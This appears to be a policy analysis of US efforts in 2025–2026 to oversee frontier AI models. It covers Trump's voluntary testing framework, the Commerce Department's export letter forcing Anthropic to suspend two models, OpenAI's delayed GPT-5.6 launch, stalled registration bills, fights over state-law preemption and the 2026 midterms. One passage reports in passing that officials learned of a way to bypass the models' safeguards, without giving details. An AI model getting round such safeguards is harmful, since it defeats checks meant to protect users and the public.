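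Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. The disclaimer limits only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give them.

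The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) listed the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. On this account, developers are helping the government defend its networks rather than asking permission to release their products.

Hawley welcomed the order but told Roll Call he would make "that sort of reporting and monitoring mandatory" through his bill with Blumenthal. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short to find the risks.

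### The export letter to Anthropic

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The letter did not detail the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards, but it considered the problem minor and shared by other companies' models.

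The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Commerce often uses such letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular buyers in China, but had never issued one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter therefore imposed a licence requirement on exports, but not on release.

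The restriction's legal basis was doubtful. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, notes that Commerce cited a rule on military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the restriction to foreigners from every country. It would have covered a French tourist in Denver who asked Fable to recommend a restaurant.

Export rules can treat the release of technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. But someone who prompts Fable gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology was not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

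Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can use a model's answers to train a copy. The essay responds that engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as this kind of export. This argument is persuasive for ordinary customers but weaker for foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since the essay accepts that such access is probably a release.

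A customer, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June. A week later, Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls. Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more with the government, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026).

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone but said it limited the launch at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

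The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner listed the questions this left unanswered, including which models the framework covered and whether developers could also share those models with foreign governments.

AI companies reached their own agreement in September, and the deadline for hiring outside auditors is December 2026. No federal statute requires these audits, though the FRONTIER Act would.

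### Is this licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together create a licensing system, although none does so alone. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, a developer would be reluctant to refuse a request from the same officials. The government can then decide, without any published standard, who gets a model first and when the public gets it. The think tank worries that an administration could favour a company in which the president's family had invested, or give one political party early access to a model before an election.

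Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action against Anthropic "the worst version" of licensing, because it followed no formal tests or agreed thresholds and came after customers had started using the models.

The administration's best answer is that the order requires nothing, and that export controls are a separate power for a particular threat. The timing gives this some support, since agencies had not finished designing the framework and Commerce could not have been punishing Anthropic for refusing to join it. Anthropic had also praised the order on the day Trump signed it. But critics had reason to suspect another motive, because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company refused to relax its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

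The delayed release of GPT-5.6 is better evidence of licensing. OpenAI had finished the model and wanted to release it, but waited for officials to agree. Nobody has identified a law that required it to wait, but the threat of a letter like the one Anthropic received may have had much the same effect. One delayed launch does not show that every developer now needs approval, and the secrecy of the framework makes that hard to check.

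### What a statute would change

The table compares these arrangements with the FRONTIER Act as introduced, including its emergency orders.

| Question | Biden's order | Trump's order | Letter to Anthropic | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | Developers' consent | Export control law, on a disputed reading | The act itself |
| Who can end it | The president | The president | Commerce | Congress |
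| What the public can see | The order and the proposed rule, but not the reports | The order, but not the framework | Nothing officially, though Bloomberg published the letter | A list of large developers, and reports on released models |
| How a company can object | Sue under general law | No right to sue under the order | Sue, with limited court review | A hearing, then federal court |

A company has few ways to hold officials to Trump's order. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so if an agency kept Larkspur's model for 60 days, Larkspur could not sue for breach of the 30-day limit. It could not rely on the licensing disclaimer either. Decisions under export law are also hard to challenge, because Congress exempted most of them from the ordinary rules on court review of agencies. A challenger would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its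 powers or violated the Constitution.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order, and the developer could ask for a hearing. The act might not have prevented the letter to Anthropic, because Commerce could have argued that a flaw in a model's safeguards was an ordinary export concern, below the act's threshold for catastrophic risk. A bill meant to prevent similar letters would need to limit the use of export controls directly.

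The main advantage of an executive order is speed. Biden's order let the Commerce Department update the compute threshold without a vote in Congress, whereas S.5616 would require a new law for each change. But Trump ended Biden's reporting duty without Congress less than 15 months after it began, and the next president could end Trump's framework as easily. A statute would give developers more reason to build permanent reporting teams, and agencies more reason to hire people to read the reports.

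## Why no registration bill has become law

S.5616, S.2938 and H.R.9925 each went to committee, and the public records list no hearing, markup or vote on any of them.

| Bill | Introduced | Committee | Time left in that Congress | Later action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.5616 | 19 December 2024 | Senate Commerce | 15 days | None |
| S.2938 | 29 September 2025 | Senate Commerce | 461 days | Blackburn became a cosponsor in March 2026 |
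| H.R.9925 | 23 July 2026 | House Energy and Commerce; House Science | 164 days | None |

Only S.2938 had a real chance of advancing. S.5616 was introduced 15 days before it lapsed, with Christmas in between, so its sponsors are unlikely to have expected a vote. Its lead sponsor, Romney, retired from the Senate the day it lapsed. H.R.9925 had more time, but the House took a six-week recess in the autumn, and LegiScan still lists the bill as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

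The Congress of 2023 and 2024 enacted fewer than 300 of more than 15,000 bills, or less than 2%. The true rate is somewhat higher because Congress often copies small bills into large ones. Still, if each of these three bills had a 2% chance, all three would fail about 94% of the time. Their failure is therefore weak evidence that members of Congress rejected registration.

### Party leaders and the 2024 road map

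In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, took charge of AI policy himself. He and three colleagues, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, held nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums between September and December. The first brought Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives together with researchers, union leaders and civil rights groups. When Schumer asked whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, everyone raised a hand, but they disagreed on whether that required a new agency. Hawley, who had published his licensing framework with Blumenthal five days earlier, stayed away and complained that the public could not watch.

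The four senators published their road map, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, on 15 May 2024. They recommended neither licences nor registration for developers. They noted that people at the forums had suggested sorting models by training compute or by use. But they asked Senate committees to consider rules based on what models can do, and to work out when the government should require an evaluation before release. Their most specific request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence.

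The road map allowed for a bill like S.5616, whose main requirement was an evaluation before release. But Schumer had returned the question to the committees with less than eight months of that Congress left and an election approaching, and Romney's group didn't introduce S.5616 until seven months later. That same week, a bipartisan House task force co-chaired by Obernolte published its final report, which advised Congress to proceed in small steps and rely mainly on the existing regulator for each industry.

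Two years later, party leaders still had no common plan. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill seemed to have a critical mass of support. Republican senators had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day, although AI companies had just issued dire warnings about their own products. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no solution ready for a vote and cited the short calendar and other priorities.

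Supporters of regulation had also divided their efforts among several plans, and supporting one did not help the others. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted federal testing, while Obernolte and Trahan wanted audits and a register. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed requiring a "kill switch" for powerful models and allowing the Department of Homeland Security to order shutdowns. Senator John Kennedy was about to introduce his own kill switch bill, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Senators said that none of the bills was moving.

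### Cruz and the Commerce Committee

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, became chair of the Senate Commerce Committee in January 2025. His position matters most for S.2938, which went to his committee. It cannot explain what happened to S.5616, which reached the committee when Maria Cantwell was chair, or to H.R.9925, a House bill.

Less than three weeks before Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S.2938, Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations that hindered them. That priority gave him little reason, as chair, to spend time on a bill with compulsory testing and fines of at least $1 million a day. This is an inference, but it fits the bill's record better than a shortage of time does.

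By September 2026 Cruz was working with John Thune, now the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar on the bill that would let the government block unsafe models. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called it the most likely route to action that year but reported that the negotiators disagreed over how far to go. On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was frustrated that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress.

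Cruz could have held a markup without Klobuchar's agreement, since Republicans had a majority on the committee. But a bill with only Republican support would have fallen short of 60 votes on the Senate floor. His control of the committee was therefore much more useful for blocking other people's bills than for passing his own.

### What the AI companies wanted

Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. At a hearing of Cruz's committee on 8 May 2025, Cruz asked him how harmful it would be for the United States to follow Europe and create a heavy-handed system of prior approval, and Altman said it would be disastrous.

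The question was loaded, and the licence Altman had suggested in 2023 was narrower than the system Cruz described. But OpenAI had also changed its position in writing. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration for a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government, with relief from state AI laws for participating companies.

In 2023 Altman had wanted licences mainly for future systems, but by 2025 OpenAI was close to building them, so a licensing requirement would now have burdened it. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that January that was nearly as good as OpenAI's best, and the new president had revoked Biden's reporting requirement. Any of these could explain Altman's change of position, and his testimony does not show which mattered most.

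AI companies disagreed about regulation. IBM had opposed licensing since 2023. In June 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly opposed a long ban on state AI laws and asked Congress for a federal transparency standard. This would be a legal requirement, but a lighter one than the compulsory testing he had wanted in 2023.

Companies and investors also spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions* that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the investment firm a16z, gave $25 million each to a network called Leading the Future. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. The network argues that regulation entrenches big companies and helps China, and it wants one federal law to replace state AI laws.

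Money alone is a poor explanation for the lack of a law. By 6 November, groups on Leading the Future's side had spent $27.9 million on the elections, while groups that wanted stronger rules had spent $44.4 million, according to Gage. These figures exclude ordinary lobbying, in which companies have more resources than their critics. They also exclude money raised but not yet spent, which can worry a member of Congress as much as actual spending.

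By September 2026, industry leaders were asking for rules again. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that their increasingly urgent warnings were running into "political intransigence in Washington". Congress did not move faster after some companies changed their minds, which suggests that their opposition had not been the main obstacle. However, it is easier for a company to call for regulation in general than to support a particular bill with fines in it.

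### A president who preferred voluntary arrangements

Donald Trump was the clearest opponent of legislation that autumn. On 14 September he called warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also said the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The export letter to Anthropic in June gives that claim some support. But officials can use such power without published rules, and it does not give Congress or the public the regular information that a register would.

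House Speaker Mike Johnson took a similar view. He told reporters the next day that AI companies could "self-police" and "self-regulate", and that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its lead over China. The main frontier bills did not propose a moratorium, though the later SAFE AI Act draft would let officials require limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow.

Johnson's view mattered because he largely controls what reaches the House floor. Solender reported that Johnson had signalled the House would not act on AI before its recess. Some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

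On 29 September, Trump, Johnson and several cabinet members had lunch with the heads of the main AI companies. The White House then released a voluntary commitment signed by the president and the executives. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that when Trump was asked why people should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he answered that their leaders were outstanding people. But the signers acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

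The voluntary approach probably reduced the pressure on Republicans to pass a bill, because they could point to something the government was already doing. Hawley, however, told Roll Call he was glad the administration was doing some testing informally but wanted a firmer process so that it would continue. In October, Democrats were still pressing the White House for answers about its secret early-access framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

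Trump's opposition cannot explain why no registration bill became law before 2025. Joe Biden was president when Romney introduced S.5616, and Biden's executive order already required developers to report to the government, but Congress still did not pass the bill.

### Preemption as the main bargaining issue

Negotiators have argued most about state laws. A federal AI law could act as a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or as a ceiling, which preempts those stricter rules. Many developers want a ceiling because they would rather follow one set of rules. Safety groups and many Democrats already have state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and will give those up only for stronger federal rules, if at all. But stricter federal rules tend to lose Republican votes, and dropping preemption gives Republicans less reason to accept any rules.

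Republicans first tried to get preemption without a federal standard. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so Republicans could pass it without Democratic votes. Cruz championed a Senate version and negotiated a five-year compromise with Blackburn, but she withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it.

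The opposition was smaller than it looks from the margin, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. Still, the vote showed that senators would not accept a years-long ban on state AI regulation while the federal government did nothing. House leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill that December, but that failed too. Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order cannot override a state law by itself.

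In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan offered a different trade in a draft that combined federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. States could still regulate how companies offer and use AI, and enforce general laws such as those against fraud. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that this ban was far narrower than the 2025 moratorium, which also covered AI systems and automated decisions.

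It can be hard to tell whether a law regulates a model's development or its use. Suppose a state requires chatbots to refuse to discuss methods of suicide with children. If Larkspur can comply by adding a filter to its website, the law regulates the product. If it has to retrain the model, Larkspur could argue that the law regulates development. The Future of Privacy Forum expected uncertainty about any law that requires developers to change how they train or test a model.

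Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three states' frontier safety laws. According to Roll Call, the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. The distinction mattered for registration because the draft did not create a federal register to replace the filings in New York and Illinois. The draft, which was meant to strengthen oversight of frontier AI, would therefore probably have ended the country's only registers of frontier developers.

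Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the preemption clause a "generational mistake" that would turn the current minimum standards into a federal maximum. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft for its bipartisan support and attention to loss of control, but said these merits did not justify preventing states from passing their own safeguards.

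The sponsors responded in H.R.9925 by adding the federal register and narrowing the preemption clause. The clause mainly targeted the states' frontier safety laws, which the bill would replace with similar federal duties. This was better for safety groups because developers would still have to file with the federal government. But states could not have gone further, for instance by making developers list their models. Roll Call reported in September that some advocates and Democrats still disliked the bill for this reason, although Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI.

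None of the three main bills of early December 2026 would preempt stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". They also report that Obernolte had not formally joined Trahan's revised bill, though the two were still talking. The loss of preemption may be the reason, but he has not said so, and the revision changed other things too. Republican Celeste Maloy sponsors the SAFE AI Act draft, which lacks preemption, so preemption is not essential to every Republican. But the bill would need far more support than one House Republican's to pass the Senate.

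### The objection of 29 September

On the day of the White House lunch, Mark Warner asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The board would set binding standards and get access to new models before release. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, gives the bill's title as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Cruz objected, which was enough to stop the bill.

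Warner said he had cut the bill down as far as possible and that every member he had talked to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act. He wanted to settle safety first and leave liability and AI's effects on jobs for later. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat and cosponsor, argued that companies heading for some of the largest IPOs in history would not voluntarily put safety ahead of their share price. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, cited safety incidents that AI companies had disclosed in recent weeks.

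Cruz said he shared the safety concerns but that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges". He also said that any federal standard had to deal with the patchwork of state laws, that the country was in a race with China, and that Congress should not legislate hastily or without both parties.

Cruz's complaint about haste had some merit, because the bill did not yet have a number and senators had not examined it in committee. But he chairs the committee that would normally consider a bill about a Commerce Department board, so he was well placed to give it a hearing. Warner is unlikely to have expected a contested bill to pass without objection, but a request for unanimous consent makes opponents object in public, which was useful to Democrats five weeks before an election.

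The objection to the Commerce Department's power matters more for the three December bills, which would all put their regulator in that department. If Cruz meant that courts should be able to check the regulator, the sponsors could meet much of his concern by letting developers appeal to a federal judge, as the Senate negotiators' draft did. If he meant that officials should have to win in court before blocking a model, the regulator would have much less power and might act too slowly in an emergency.

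Cruz opposed bills from both parties. The day after opposing Warner's, he blocked a bill by Blackburn, a Republican, that would let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Warner promised to keep pushing his bill but expected Congress to be away until after the election. Two of his less contentious bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the IRS, passed the Senate.

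### Critics who wanted more, and critics who wanted nothing

Some groups that wanted federal regulation were willing to oppose a bill they thought too weak. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organizations wrote to the Senate's leaders, setting out what they called the minimum they would expect from a federal framework. They asked for binding standards, independent evaluations and a strong federal floor that states could exceed. They wrote that Congress should not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

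H.R.9925 as introduced would have failed this test because it had no government-set safety standards and displaced state laws. The signatories did not ask for a register. Their five individual supporters included Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, which contains New York's registration requirement. These groups did not consider a federal register valuable enough to justify giving up state laws.

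Other critics thought the bills would do harm even if they were better drafted. The Washington Examiner reported that industry, civil society and labour groups had all opposed the June draft, though it considered the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action. Leading the Future argues that regulation protects big companies from competition. This is a serious objection to licensing but a weak one to the register in H.R.9925, which doesn't cover small companies. Leading the Future's supporters can more plausibly argue that a register is a first step, since Congress could later add conditions to it.

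Tillis took a position between the two groups. He rejected Trump's description of the danger as a hoax, but he wanted the industry to write its own rules first, with some form of certification and consequences for companies that broke them. Congress could then turn some of those rules into law. This would produce rules that companies could follow, but it would also let them decide how strict those rules were, which the 20 organizations most wanted to avoid.

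### What the 2026 elections change

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, wrote that the result gives them new power over legislation, investigations, spending and nominations. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote the morning after the election that the party might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats, and judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

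It is less clear what voters wanted Congress to do about frontier models. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim thought AI had decided few races outside certain local contests and ballot measures. Both can be true, because people can care about an issue without changing their vote. The poll question also combined AI with data centres, which many communities oppose because of their electricity use, so the result is weak evidence about support for a register.

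The most direct change will be in the committees, where Cruz will lose the Commerce chair in January 2027 and Cantwell, the senior Democrat, is in line to replace him. She opposes a light-touch approach, does not want a weak federal standard to displace state laws, and has called for independent testing. A bill like S.2938 would have a much better chance of a hearing under her, though she might prefer her own framework. In the House, Democratic leaders will control the floor. Solender reported that Lieu has privately proposed that they create a bipartisan select committee on AI.

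Even with a majority of 56 senators, Democrats would need at least four Republican votes to end debate on a contested bill. They could not easily avoid this requirement through a budget bill, as Republicans tried with the moratorium, because Senate rules restrict those bills mainly to taxes and spending, and a duty to register is neither. Cruz or any other senator could still block a request for unanimous consent.

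Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump also keeps his veto. If every member voted, an override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Under Hashim's projections, Democrats would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. Some Republicans who favour AI rules might vote for a bill but not to override a president of their own party.

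Preemption is therefore likely to be a subject of the next negotiation. Democrats can now refuse to give up state laws and still get their bills through House committees and probably the full House. In the Senate, they may have to offer Cruz and his colleagues something in return for their votes. A short preemption clause limited to frontier safety, like the one in H.R.9925, is an obvious candidate, but the groups that signed the September letter would probably fight it.

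Sponsors could also try to put a registration duty into the annual defence bill, which members of both parties want to pass. Trump would then have to veto the whole bill to block the duty. He vetoed that year's defence bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode him.
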